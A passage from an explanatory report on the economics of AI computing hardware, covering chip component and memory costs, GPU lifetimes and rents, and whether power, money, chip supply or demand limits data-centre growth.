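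For the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon combined, Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The 63% figure has a range of 54–73% if all the uncertain prices are at their extremes. Packaging fell from 19% to 15%, and the processor dies stayed near 13–14%. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the four companies' yearly spending on components grew from $22 billion to $52 billion, and memory made up about two-thirds of the increase. Newer chips have more memory, with 288 gigabytes on Nvidia's B300 compared with 141 on the H200.

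The price per gigabyte is now rising too, because memory makers can't meet demand. Bernstein expects Rubin's type of memory to go from $16.60 per gigabyte to about $53 in 2027. That would raise the cost of memory for a 288-gigabyte GPU from $4,800 to $15,300, which is more than twice the entire production cost of a B200.

The effect on the buyer's price depends on the seller. If the B200's memory doubled in price and Nvidia passed on only the extra $2,900, the chip would cost 9% more. If Nvidia instead kept its 80% margin, the price would rise by $14,500, or 45%. Bernstein assumes Nvidia will pass on its higher costs.

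Chip-level margins overstate what Nvidia earns on a whole system, since it probably sells trays and boards at lower margins than the chips inside them. Its overall gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter it reported in November 2026, and it forecast 71–72% for the next one, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing.

### When a cheaper, slower chip costs less

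A chip at half its rival's price can be slower and still be the better buy, but it must be more than half as fast. Each server needs power, cooling and space whatever its speed, so a slower one spreads those costs over less work.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8*, give a formula for comparing two systems that handle the same traffic. FP8 is an 8-bit number format. If *s* is the share of system B's total cost that goes on servers, the formula can be written as:

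**cost of A ÷ cost of B = (s × price ratio + 1 − s) ÷ throughput ratio**

Both ratios are A's value per server divided by B's. The formula assumes each server needs the same amount of infrastructure. Kim and colleagues use 50% for *s* in their examples, while Epoch AI's cost model suggests about 60%. The table shows the cost of a half-price system relative to its rival.

| Throughput of the half-price system | Relative cost, servers 50% of total | Relative cost, servers 60% of total |
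|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 70% | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.40 |

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has claimed that competitors' chips would not be cheap enough even if they were free. By this formula, the claim would be true only of competitors whose servers have less than 40–50% of the throughput of Nvidia's.

The throughput ratio has to come from the buyer's own workload. Kim and colleagues compared Intel's Gaudi 2 with the H100, whose rated 8-bit speed is 2.3 times as high. The H100 was up to twice as fast in prefill, but the two were about equal in decode with a small Llama model and a batch of 64. Decode multiplies long, thin matrices, and the Gaudi 2 was between 1.9 and 3.6 times as fast as the H100 on these.

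The study gives no prices, but if a Gaudi 2 server cost half as much as an H100 server and *s* were 50%, Gaudi 2 would be 25% cheaper for decode and up to 50% more expensive for prefill. A buyer going by rated speeds would expect it to cost over 70% more for both. The H100's result depends partly on software. Switching to 8-bit numbers doubles its rated speed but sped up decode by less than 25%, so better software could change the ranking.

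### Many small chips or a few large ones

On a fixed budget, the best purchase can be chips that are far slower than the fastest available. *Wattlytics* (Afzal, Hager and Wellein, 2026) presents a calculator for such purchases and tests it with molecular simulations on a budget of €10 million. That sum has to cover five years of ownership, including electricity at €0.21 per kilowatt-hour.

Nvidia's H100 and the similar GH200 cost roughly $30,000 each, while its L4 costs about $3,500. In one set of simulations, the L4 ran at between a quarter and a half of the GH200's speed, and the L40S, another cheaper Nvidia chip, nearly matched the GH200. Spending the budget on either the L4 or the L40S bought 3.2 to 3.8 times as much simulation work as spending it on the more expensive chips.

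The L40S usually provided more compute for the same money than the L4, even though each chip costs more and draws more power. With a cheaper chip, servers and infrastructure make up a larger share of a system's capital cost, about half for the L4 compared with 15% for the L40S.

These results can reverse when one job has to run across all the chips. Afzal and colleagues first assume that each added server reduces the group's speed by 0.1%, which leaves 1,149 L4s with 75% of their combined speed. If the reduction is 0.5% per server, the L4s keep only 24%, and the H100 and GH200 become the better purchase. This model of the losses is deliberately pessimistic. Independent jobs don't lose any speed, so the cheaper chips remain the better purchase for them.

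Large language models are less suited to small chips than molecular simulations are. An L4 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would need at least three L4s just to store the weights, and the chips would have to exchange results for every token. A company that serves small models, each on its own chip, is closer to the study's conditions and could see some of the same savings.

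### How long chips keep their value

In Epoch AI's cost model, computing costs almost twice as much if chips last three years as if they last seven, and investors disagree about which is closer to the truth. Michael Burry, who bets against stocks he thinks are overpriced, argues that AI chips last three years or less and that large technology companies inflate their profits by assuming longer lives. According to Data Gravity, Microsoft, Google and Oracle spread the cost of AI servers over four to six years in their accounts, and CoreWeave over six. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's lenders also accepted a six-year life, with no resale value at the end.

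Hardware failure is not the main limit on how long a GPU stays in service. Zeoli (2026) notes in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Google's cloud kept one Nvidia chip model in service for nine years and Microsoft's kept another for eight, and that failure was not why either company retired them. At one US research centre, staff replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s per year. These rates rest on only six replaced cards, but they are far below what Meta's frequent training interruptions might suggest, because most interruptions are resolved by a restart without replacing a card.

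The argument for assuming a short chip life is that newer chips reduce the value of old ones. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, explains the reasoning in the interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. Every two years or so, Nvidia triples or quadruples performance while raising the price by 50–100%. If customers could buy as many new chips as they wanted, nobody would pay more for an old one than the same work costs on a new one. An H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would then rent for about $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. But when new chips are scarce, Patel points out, the rent depends on what customers can earn with the chip, and better AI models have raised that amount.

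Rental prices have so far supported the second view. Crosley's *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (2025) describes a fall in H100 rents during 2024 and 2025, when many new providers entered the market. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise. The market was still tight in September, when 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026) reported that rents had risen 22% in a month. October figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

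| Date | H100 rent per hour | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $3.06 | Silicon Data index |
| June 2025 | $2.36 | Silicon Data index |
| August 2026 | $2.69 | Ornn, a trading platform for computing |
| September 2026 | $3.28 | Ornn |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | Index of completed deals |
| October 2026 | $3.53 | Median of advertised prices |

The measures differ too much to give an exact trend, as the two figures for October show. Even so, the H100 rents for nearly three times the $1 expected if supply were unlimited. Patel puts the cost of owning one at $1.40 an hour over five years, or about $61,000. An H100 rented around the clock from September 2024 to October 2026 at an assumed average of $2.60 an hour would have earned about $47,000, which is over three-quarters of the five-year cost.

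The same rents affect training costs for anyone who buys computing by the hour. The training run in the earlier example would take 4.4 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, which comes to $6.2 million at Patel's ownership cost and $12.1 million at October's transaction price.

Older chips can lose value even while rents for the H100 are high. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks advertised prices in three age groups. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for the newest chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45, and for chips from 2020 to 2023 it rose from $1.35 to $1.60. For older chips it fell by 40%, to $1.06. The mix of chips and providers in each group changes from month to month, but the pattern suggests that the shortage has only delayed the loss of value.

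Some customers are nevertheless committing to old hardware for years. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave has signed contracts running into 2029 for A100s. One explanation, from Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, is that freely downloadable models create demand for cheap computing on older chips. Ornn has an interest in an active rental market, but the argument is plausible because an old chip costs little to keep running. At Epoch AI's electricity price and average load, an H100 with its share of the server and cooling uses about 9 cents of electricity an hour. An owner with spare power would keep renting it out at $0.70 an hour, though at a site short of power, a newer chip might earn more from the same electricity.

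A buyer can therefore work out how long a chip must earn a given rent to pay for itself. In Data Gravity's example, a GB300 rack that is busy 80% of the time, with a 6.4% cost of capital, costs $4.87 per hour of use over three years or $2.95 over six. The slightly older B200 rented for $6.75 an hour in September. At that rent, the purchase would pay off even if the chips were worthless after three years. If the rent halved as soon as the rack was installed, the chips would have to keep earning for about five years.

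## Finding the binding limit at a site

Filling a 100-megawatt site with Nvidia GB200s costs about $3.8 billion. An owner with $3 billion would run out of money before using all the power, while an owner with $5 billion would use all the power and have more than $1 billion left. Because their limits differ, a new chip can be a good purchase for one and a bad one for the other.

### The smallest of four numbers

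An owner can run only as many chips as the scarcest input allows:

**chips in use = min(power ÷ all-in power per chip, money ÷ all-in cost per chip, chips obtainable, chips that demand can fill)**

"Min" means the smallest of the four numbers in brackets. Power and all-in power must both be IT power or both be site power. Money and all-in cost must both be up-front sums or both be yearly ones.

Epoch AI's cost model puts the up-front cost at $38 per watt of IT power. A GB200 at full power takes about 2 kilowatts all-in, so each one costs about $76,000, including its share of the building and network. The table assumes that suppliers can deliver 60,000 GPUs and that customers have work for 70,000.

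| Most GPUs a 100 MW site can run, by limit | Owner with $3 billion | Owner with $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Money | 39,500 | 65,800 |
| Chips obtainable | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Demand | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| GPUs in use | 39,500 | 50,000 |

A larger grid connection would not help the first owner. The second could use another 20 megawatts, enough to power 10,000 more GPUs, and would then run out of chips to buy.

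All four numbers must be for the same date, because a site limited by its grid connection this year may be limited by chip supply next year.

### The dollars-per-watt test

Often the real question is whether power or money runs out first. Power does if it allows fewer chips than money does:

**power ÷ all-in power per chip < money ÷ all-in cost per chip**

Rearranging gives a test that needs no chip count:

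**money ÷ power > all-in cost per chip ÷ all-in power per chip**

The left side is the owner's funds per watt, and the right side is the cost of equipping a watt. The owner with $3 billion has $30 per watt, which is less than the $38 needed, so money is the binding limit. The owner with $5 billion has $50 per watt, which is more than needed, so power is the binding limit.

The threshold depends on what the owner still has to buy. Servers and network equipment account for about $24 of the $38. So if the building and substation already exist, $3 billion is more than enough to fill the site, and its owner is power-limited too.

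Newer hardware raises the threshold. Bernstein's estimate for a Vera Rubin site works out at roughly $54 to $60 per watt of IT power, depending on how much of the site's power counts as IT. At that price, even the owner with $5 billion would run out of money before running out of power.

### What a new chip is worth under each limit

Suppose a new chip is *a* times as fast as the old one, needs *b* times the all-in power and has *d* times the all-in cost. Speed means delivered speed on the owner's work, so *a* already includes any change in utilisation.

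If power is the limit, the site can hold 1/*b* as many new chips as old ones. Each new chip does *a* times the work, so total compute changes by a factor of *a/b*. If money is the limit, the owner can afford 1/*d* as many chips, and compute changes by a factor of *a/d*. If supply is the limit, the owner gets the same number of chips as before, and compute changes by the full factor of *a*.

The table compares two hypothetical chips. The fast chip has *a* = 2, *b* = 1.6 and *d* = 1.5. The efficient chip has *a* = 1.3, *b* = 0.9 and *d* = 1.6.

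| Binding limit | Change in compute | Fast chip | Efficient chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | *a/b* | 1.25 | 1.44 |
| Money | *a/d* | 1.33 | 0.81 |
| Supply | *a* | 2.00 | 1.30 |
| Demand | none | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The efficient chip is the better choice when power is the limit. When money is the limit, it is worse than the old chip, because the owner can afford so few that total compute falls by 19%. When demand is the limit, neither the efficient chip nor the fast chip gives the owner more useful work, but the owner needs only half as many fast chips as old ones, which cuts the cost of the same work by a quarter.

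Afzal and colleagues built much the same choice into their purchasing calculator, which can hold the budget, the power, the number of GPUs or the required performance fixed. Their specifications also show why *b* has to include the power used by other equipment. Nvidia's L40 has three times the 32-bit speed of its L4, at 4.2 times the rated power (300 watts against 72) and about 2.1 times the price. The L4 therefore does more arithmetic per watt of rated power, but the L40 does more per watt of total power once the other equipment needs more than about 43 watts per card. At 100 watts per card, the low end of what Apartsin and Aperstein allowed for the rest of a server, the L40 does 28% more arithmetic with the same total power.

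### When an upgrade changes the limit

The factors *a/b*, *a/d* and *a* give the right answer only if the same limit binds before and after the upgrade. To check, multiply each limit, counted in old chips, by its own factor and take the smallest result:

**new compute = min(power limit × *a/b*, money limit × *a/d*, supply limit × *a*, demand limit)**

The next table does this for the 100-megawatt site, with the GB200 as the old chip. One unit of compute is the work of one GB200. For now, we assume that only power and money are scarce.

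| Budget | Old chip | Fast chip | Efficient chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | 39,500 | 52,600 | 32,100 |
| $5 billion | 50,000 | 62,500 | 53,500 |
| $8 billion | 50,000 | 62,500 | 72,200 |

With $5 billion, the site is power-limited on the old chip, and switching to the efficient chip increases its compute by only 7%. Equipping the site with the efficient chip costs $67.60 per watt, but the owner has $50 per watt, so the money runs out while a quarter of the power is still unused. If the budget covered all the power, the efficient chip would deliver 1.44 times the old chip's compute. The efficient chip delivers more compute than the fast one only if the budget is above about $5.8 billion.

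A much better chip can also change which limit binds. By rated 8-bit speed, a Rubin GPU is 3.5 times as fast as a GB200. Bernstein's figures imply that it has about 2.4 times the all-in cost and, in Meta's plan, about 1.6 times the all-in power. For the owner with $5 billion, the power limit would allow a gain of 2.2 times, the value of *a/b*, but the budget would run out at 1.9 times. If customers still had work for only 70,000 GB200s, the useful gain would be 1.4 times. Demand would then limit the site instead of power, and the owner would have done better to buy fewer Rubin GPUs.

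### What one more megawatt is worth

The marginal value of power is what one more megawatt would earn after the owner has paid for everything else needed to use it. Economists call this a shadow price. An input that doesn't limit output has a shadow price of zero, even if it is essential.

A megawatt of IT power runs about 500 GB200s. Epoch AI's model puts the total cost at $8.5 million a year, including $0.6 million for electricity, so everything else costs $7.9 million. The table assumes that customers rent the GPUs for 70% of all hours. The top rent is September's price for the closely related B200.

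| Rent per GPU-hour | Yearly revenue per megawatt | Left to pay for power | Compared with the electricity bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.75 | $20.7 million | $12.8 million | About 22 times |
| $3.38 | $10.3 million | $2.4 million | About 4 times |
| $2.00 | $6.1 million | −$1.8 million | Not worth equipping |

This explains how electricity can be only 7% of the cost of computing and still stop a site from growing. The 7% reflects the utility's price, but the capacity of the grid connection limits growth. At the highest rent in the table, the owner would still break even if electricity cost $1.80 per kilowatt-hour, over 20 times the price in Epoch AI's model.

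In the last row, extra power is worth nothing because the owner would lose money on the new chips installed to use it. Another megawatt has value only if rents stay above about $2.60.

Valuing power by the tokens it can produce gives far higher figures. In *What is a Megawatt Worth?*, Dborin estimates that a megawatt can power about seven GB300 racks. Rented around the clock at about $6 per GPU-hour, they would bring in $26 million a year. Dborin calculates that selling tokens from open models would typically bring in 3 to 10 times as much, assuming steady demand for every token all year. Dborin, who founded an inference company, adds that selling the tokens is harder than producing them. For a company that struggles to sell its tokens, demand is the binding limit, and an extra megawatt would be worth much less than the token revenue suggests.

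Extra power is also worth little if work can easily move. *Unlocking Heterogeneous Accelerator Flexibility in AI Data Centers* (Lyu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) models two small sites, one in London with a peak limit of 125 kilowatts and one in Edinburgh with a limit of 185. The London site reached its limit for only three hours in the evening, and without the limits its demand would have peaked about 5 kilowatts higher. Keeping both sites within their limits raised the total cost by only £13.17 a day, or 0.25%, because work could move to other hours or to the other site, and the mix of chips could change. When work could not move between sites, the London site left so many requests unanswered that it incurred a penalty of nearly £10,000 a day, though the size of that penalty is an assumption.

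The prices customers pay rarely reflect these limits. *Locational Marginal Pricing of Compute* (2026) notes that most contracts charge a constant price throughout the day, and proposes a price that would change with whichever limits bind at the time.

### What a year's delay costs

Most power-limited owners will eventually get more power, so they lose time. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, models a 100-megawatt US data centre filled with GB200s. The project is worth about $10 billion over its life. Starting a year late costs $543 million of that, and doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million. An owner should therefore be willing to pay twice the normal price for power that arrives a year sooner.

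The loss is much smaller than a year's revenue, which would be more than $2 billion at full capacity, because a delay in the model moves the whole project later, including the purchase of the chips. At the model's 6% cost of capital, receiving $10 billion of value a year late costs about $570 million, which is close to the report's own figure.

An owner who has already bought the chips loses more. Servers and network equipment for 100 megawatts cost about $2.4 billion, or nearly $600 million a year over five years of use, and they age even when idle. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say idle chips could become more common as companies sign longer contracts with chip designers and have to accept deliveries on fixed dates.

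The estimate also depends on an initial rent of $10 per GPU-hour, well above the September price of a B200. Lower rents would make the project less valuable and a delay less costly. Doubling the electricity price would still cost about the same, so it could cost more than the delay.

In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) include the cost of delay in the cost of energy. They compare a grid connection, an on-site gas plant, and solar panels with batteries. For each, they start with the lifetime cost per kilowatt-hour and add the value of the computing that the owner loses while building it. For the solar sites, they also compare ordinary alternating-current wiring with direct current, which avoids some conversion losses.

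Direct current saves 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 18%, which implies an average cost of around 41 cents, about five times the grid price in Epoch AI's model. The direct-current option is still the cheapest in 85% of US locations when the computing lost to delays is counted, because a grid connection can take more than five years in some regions and a gas turbine can take four to seven. If gas plants arrive sooner, it is cheapest in 55% of locations.

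By the earlier calculation, paying 41 cents instead of 8 would raise the annual cost of a megawatt by about $2.3 million. That is easily worthwhile at a rent of $6.75, but it would use up nearly all the surplus at half that rent. A site can therefore relax a power limit by paying more for power, which raises the all-in cost per chip.

### When to replace old chips

At a site with no spare power, a new chip can run only if an old one stops. The owner has already paid for the old chips, so their purchase price no longer matters. The new ones still have to earn back theirs:

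**replace if new chips' earnings per watt − their annualised cost per watt > old chips' earnings per watt**

Electricity and building costs per watt are about the same whether the owner keeps the old chips or replaces them, so they cancel out. If the owner can sell the old chips, the proceeds count in favour of replacing them.

The next table applies the rule to one megawatt, using the chip counts from Meta's plan and September rents, with chips rented 70% of the time. The assumptions are that a GB200 earns the same rent as a B200 and costs $48,000, including its share of the server and network, as in Epoch AI's model.

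| One megawatt of IT power | Keep the H100s | Replace with GB200s |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 720 | 573 |
| Rent per hour | $3.28 | $6.75 |
| Yearly revenue | $14.5 million | $23.7 million |
| Annualised cost of new equipment | None | $6.6 million |
| Remainder | $14.5 million | $17.1 million |

Replacing the H100s earns the owner an extra $2.6 million a year. The gain disappears if a new GPU costs more than about $67,000, and an installed GB300 costs about $79,000. At seven racks per megawatt, a GB300 would have to rent for about $7.80 an hour to beat an H100 at $3.28, or about $7 to beat one at $2.74, the rate EconoTimes reported for October. Dborin puts the market rate for a GB300 near $6. On these figures, more compute per watt is necessary but not enough to make replacement profitable, so even a power-limited owner who rents out GPUs should keep the H100s for now.

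An owner that uses the chips for its own models may value the extra computing at more than the market rent, which makes replacing chips early more attractive.

The rule reverses when a site is short of chips but not power. The owner can then add new chips without switching off old ones, so switching one off would only reduce the site's output. The owner should keep every chip that earns more than it costs to run, as an H100 easily does.

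A site can be short of both power and new chips. Suppose a site's 100 H100s use all its power, and its supplier can deliver only 40 new chips, each 2.4 times as fast as an H100 and needing 1.25 times the power. The new chips need as much power as 50 H100s, so they replace 50, and the site's output rises from 100 to 146 (50 from the remaining H100s and 96 from the new chips). If the owner retired all 100 H100s, output would fall to 96. With enough power to run all 140 chips, it would be 196.

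Recent contracts fit the case for keeping old chips. Tom's Hardware reports that CoreWeave rebooked a batch of H100s at 95% of the original price as soon as the first contract ended. Nvidia's finance chief says six-year-old A100s still run at full utilisation. Both companies benefit if investors believe chips last a long time, but CoreWeave's signed contract is stronger evidence than a forecast would be.

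### Signs an outsider can use

Companies rarely publish their power, budgets and chip deliveries together, so outsiders have to infer the limit from indirect signs.

Chips in storage are a classic sign of a power limit, but they can also mean that buildings aren't ready. In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", according to TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory*. He blamed a lack of "warm shells", which Techzine's *Satya Nadella* explains are empty buildings with power and other infrastructure in place. Microsoft could therefore have lacked electricity, finished buildings or both, and a new power plant would solve only the lack of electricity.

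Chips can also sit idle because demand is weak. On 30 November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. If unsold servers accumulate while rental rates fall, weak demand is a more likely explanation than a power shortage, which would push rates up.

High rents show that computing is scarce, but not why. 정 attributes September's jump in H100 rents to companies that could not get enough newer chips. A shortage of powered buildings could have had the same effect, since it also keeps new chips out of service. Rents are also volatile. The H100's ranged from about $2.50 to over $3 in the month before 정's report.

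Long queues for grid connections suggest a power limit, but many of the requests are speculative. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that, according to industry insiders, two-thirds of data centres' power requests disappear when developers have to pay. Some figures also cover power plants rather than data centres. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* reports that the median wait to connect a power plant rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. Such delays can restrict the electricity supply, but they don't show how long a particular data centre will wait.

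Chip sellers have a commercial interest in which limit buyers focus on. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* calls power "the ultimate constraint". SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Jensen Huang told investors on an August 2025 call that performance per watt "drives directly to revenues". This is true at a power-limited site, but it also favors a company with expensive chips, because *a/b* doesn't include their price. SiliconANGLE adds the missing condition that the extra revenue must exceed the extra cost over the chip's life.

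Unusual financing can be a sign that money is the limit. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* (2026) describes a programme in which Nvidia guarantees a minimum revenue to companies that rent out its GPUs. Such a guarantee suggests that the companies have power and access to chips but can't borrow enough. It may also mean that money is short partly because lenders doubt future demand.

How a company runs its chips is harder to observe but more informative. Lowering their power limits, as Meta did, suggests a shortage of power, although an owner with too few customers may also do this to save electricity.

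Comparing an old chip's rent with its second-hand price can help distinguish a chip shortage from a power shortage. Both should be high if chips are scarce, but if power is scarce, the rent may be high while the second-hand price is low, because a buyer would have nowhere to plug the chip in. A low second-hand price can also mean that buyers expect rents to fall, so the comparison works best when long rental contracts show what customers expect to pay.

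## Which limit binds the industry as a whole

In 2026 a shortage of advanced chips and memory probably limited AI computing more than a shortage of electricity did. Electricity still delayed many sites, and some companies ran out of money before chips or electricity limited them. The main limit has changed over time, and by late November there were signs that it might be changing again.

### Better chips or more power

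In September 2024 the largest AI data centre was Colossus 1 in Memphis, with computing power equivalent to 100,000 H100s. By May 2026 the largest was Meta's Prometheus, equivalent to 760,000. Epoch AI finds that the record for compute at one site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened. The record for IT power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page.

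A doubling time converts to yearly growth like this:

**growth per year = 2^(12 ÷ months to double)**

Dividing the growth in compute by the growth in power leaves the growth in compute per watt.

| At the record site | Time to double | Growth per year | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 7 months | 3.3 times | 100% |
| IT power | 10 months | 2.3 times | 70% |
| Compute per watt | 23 months | 1.4 times | 30% |

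At these rates, compute would double ten times in 70 months and power seven times, so growth in power accounts for seven of every ten doublings in compute. If the largest site had kept using the same amount of power, better chips would have doubled its compute in two years. With the growth in power, its compute rises almost elevenfold over the same period.

The 1.4 figure agrees well with Epoch AI's separate estimate that the energy efficiency of leading AI GPUs has improved by 40% a year. For a broader set of GPUs, Epoch AI estimates 26% a year.

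However, the two estimates aren't fully independent. When Epoch AI knows which chips a site has, it calculates the site's power from the number of chips and the power each server draws (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026), so compute per watt at those sites partly repeats the chips' specifications. The power figures are also approximate, with about 80% falling within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An error that large at one end of a two-year trend would change the estimated efficiency gain to 1.2 or 1.7 times per year, although a trend through several sites should be more reliable.

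The largest sites by compute and by power can also be different. In November 2026, Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which serves Anthropic, had the most IT power, at about 1,037 megawatts, but Colossus 2 had more computing capacity with only 946 megawatts. H100-equivalents measure rated speed, so the calculation leaves out any change in utilisation.

Plans for the next two years fall short of the power trend. If the record for a single site's power kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 3.6 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2028. The largest site on Epoch AI's list for that date, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should have about 2.3 gigawatts. A bigger site could still be running by then, because the list includes only projects already under construction and the largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years. The shortfall may be an early sign of a slowdown,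 but we can't tell the cause from it.

### World totals

Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had delivered roughly 15 million H100-equivalents to customers by late 2025, and that all the chips sold by then need 30 gigawatts. That is 2 kilowatts of site power per H100-equivalent. A new site needs about half as much. In Meta's plan, a GB200 at full power takes about 2.4 kilowatts of site power and counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, which is just under 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

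Epoch AI reported that the world's total 8-bit rated speed grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that rate holds, a rough estimate for late 2026 is 39 million H100-equivalents, up from 15 million. If compute per watt also improves 1.4-fold, the power needed would grow 1.9-fold, from 30 gigawatts to about 56. Patel expects the United States alone to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026, which is consistent with a worldwide increase of 26.

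An input can limit the growth of compute even when its own supply is growing fast. Most of the growth in compute has come from using more power, and compute might have grown faster still if more power had been available. Finding the limit therefore requires knowing what stopped companies from installing more compute.

### The case for power

Meta's engineers plan their sites around power as the scarce input, and many analysts take the same view of the United States as a whole. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the binding constraint on US computing and access to chips a secondary concern. New sites in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, can wait up to seven years for power. The paper also states that the largest cloud companies cannot get enough electricity for the chips they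 already own.

US power plants could in theory produce 172 gigawatts more in 2024 than in 2010. But grid operators plan for the hours of highest demand, and they count only the share of each type of plant's capacity that they can rely on in those hours. PJM, the largest US grid operator, counts 84% of a coal plant's capacity, 78% of a gas plant's and 13% of a solar farm's, so replacing 1 gigawatt of coal takes 1.1 gigawatts of gas or 6.5 of solar. CSIS applies these percentages to the whole country and finds that dependable capacity has not grown since 2010 and may have fallen. Each new gigawatt of data centres therefore needs a new gigawatt of dependable supply in the same region.

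Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, disagrees about the cause, arguing that America has enough electricity but takes too long to connect new plants and data centres to the grid. Grid operators must study how each project will change the flow of power, and they take projects in order of application, so valuable ones wait behind weaker ones. They also give little credit to projects that offer to supply their own power for short periods.

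These accounts conflict less than they seem to. CSIS counts capacity in the few hours of peak demand, and by its own figures the US coal fleet produced only 42% of its potential output in 2023. A data centre that could run on batteries or generators during those hours would need much less new grid capacity. If grid operators rewarded that flexibility, some sites could probably connect years earlier. Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* quotes the finance academic Juan Arismendi-Zambrano, who similarly attributes the shortage more to local bottlenecks than to a global lack of electricity.

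By contrast, Ho, Edelman and colleagues argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think (*Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, a newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *AI energy use* page). One good reason to agree is that electricity is a small enough part of the cost of computing that companies can pay several times the usual price to get it sooner.

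### The case for silicon

Factories make AI chips by printing many copies of a processor on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, March 2026) argued that the industry had moved past its earlier shortages of packaging and data-centre power, and was now short of memory and of wafers from N3, TSMC's family of 3-nanometre manufacturing processes.

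The N3 shortage arose because nearly everyone moved to the same process at once. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUs from version 7 on and Amazon's Trainium3 all use it, and so do the processors and network chips around them. N3 had mainly been used for phone and PC chips. Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that AI will account for just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

TSMC can't add capacity quickly. Its capital spending didn't exceed its previous peak until 2025, more than two years after the AI boom began. Before it can install more machines, it must build more cleanroom, the dust-free factory space where they operate. Chiam and colleagues expect N3 lines to run above their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026 and supply to stay short for two years.

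In the meantime, AI companies can get more wafers mainly by taking them from phone makers. Moving a quarter of the phone industry's 437,000 N3 wafers to AI would yield about 700,000 extra Rubin GPUs. At Nvidia's figure of 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, they would need about 1.75 gigawatts of site power. Their combined rated 8-bit speed would equal that of about 6 million H100s, or two-fifths of everything delivered by late 2025.

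Those GPUs would still need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM uses the same wafers as ordinary computer memory, and the same companies often make both. Each bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary memory, and the ratio is rising towards four with the newest type of HBM. New chips also carry more HBM. Rubin has 50% more than the first Blackwell GPUs, and its successor, Rubin Ultra, should have about four times as much as Rubin.

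Weaker sales of phones and PCs would free some memory capacity for HBM. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in consumer shipments would free memory equal to almost 80% of the year's HBM demand, measured in bits. But HBM needs three times the capacity per bit, so the same wafers could meet only about 27% of that demand. Their central forecast is a fall of 10–15%, which they believe memory makers have already planned for.

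Memory makers also have less reason than before to switch production to HBM. They used to earn more on it than on ordinary memory, but by March 2026 ordinary memory had become so expensive that it was about as profitable, or more so. AI companies will therefore have to offer more for HBM to get more of it.

Packaging, which had earlier limited the supply of AI chips, was becoming easier to obtain. Other companies can do some of the work, and TSMC has no reason to build packaging lines for processors it can't make. The next shortage may be further up the supply chain. Patel expects the largest constraint by 2030 to be the supply of machines from ASML, the Dutch company whose equipment prints the finest circuits. He also argues that the United States will manage to expand its power supply.

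### The case for money

The Information calls capital the primary bottleneck. It cites Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion and a McKinsey projection that data centre demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, which together imply an investment of about $7 trillion. The article introduces a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out GPUs and borrow heavily to buy them.

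Even the largest companies are using up their own cash. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that in the third quarter Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would start spending more cash on equipment and buildings than their operations bring in. To keep expanding, they would then have to borrow, raise money from shareholders or draw on savings.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) tests the argument on Anthropic. When the company announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Lenders still provided nearly $50 billion for its computing, much of it before its revenue rose sharply.

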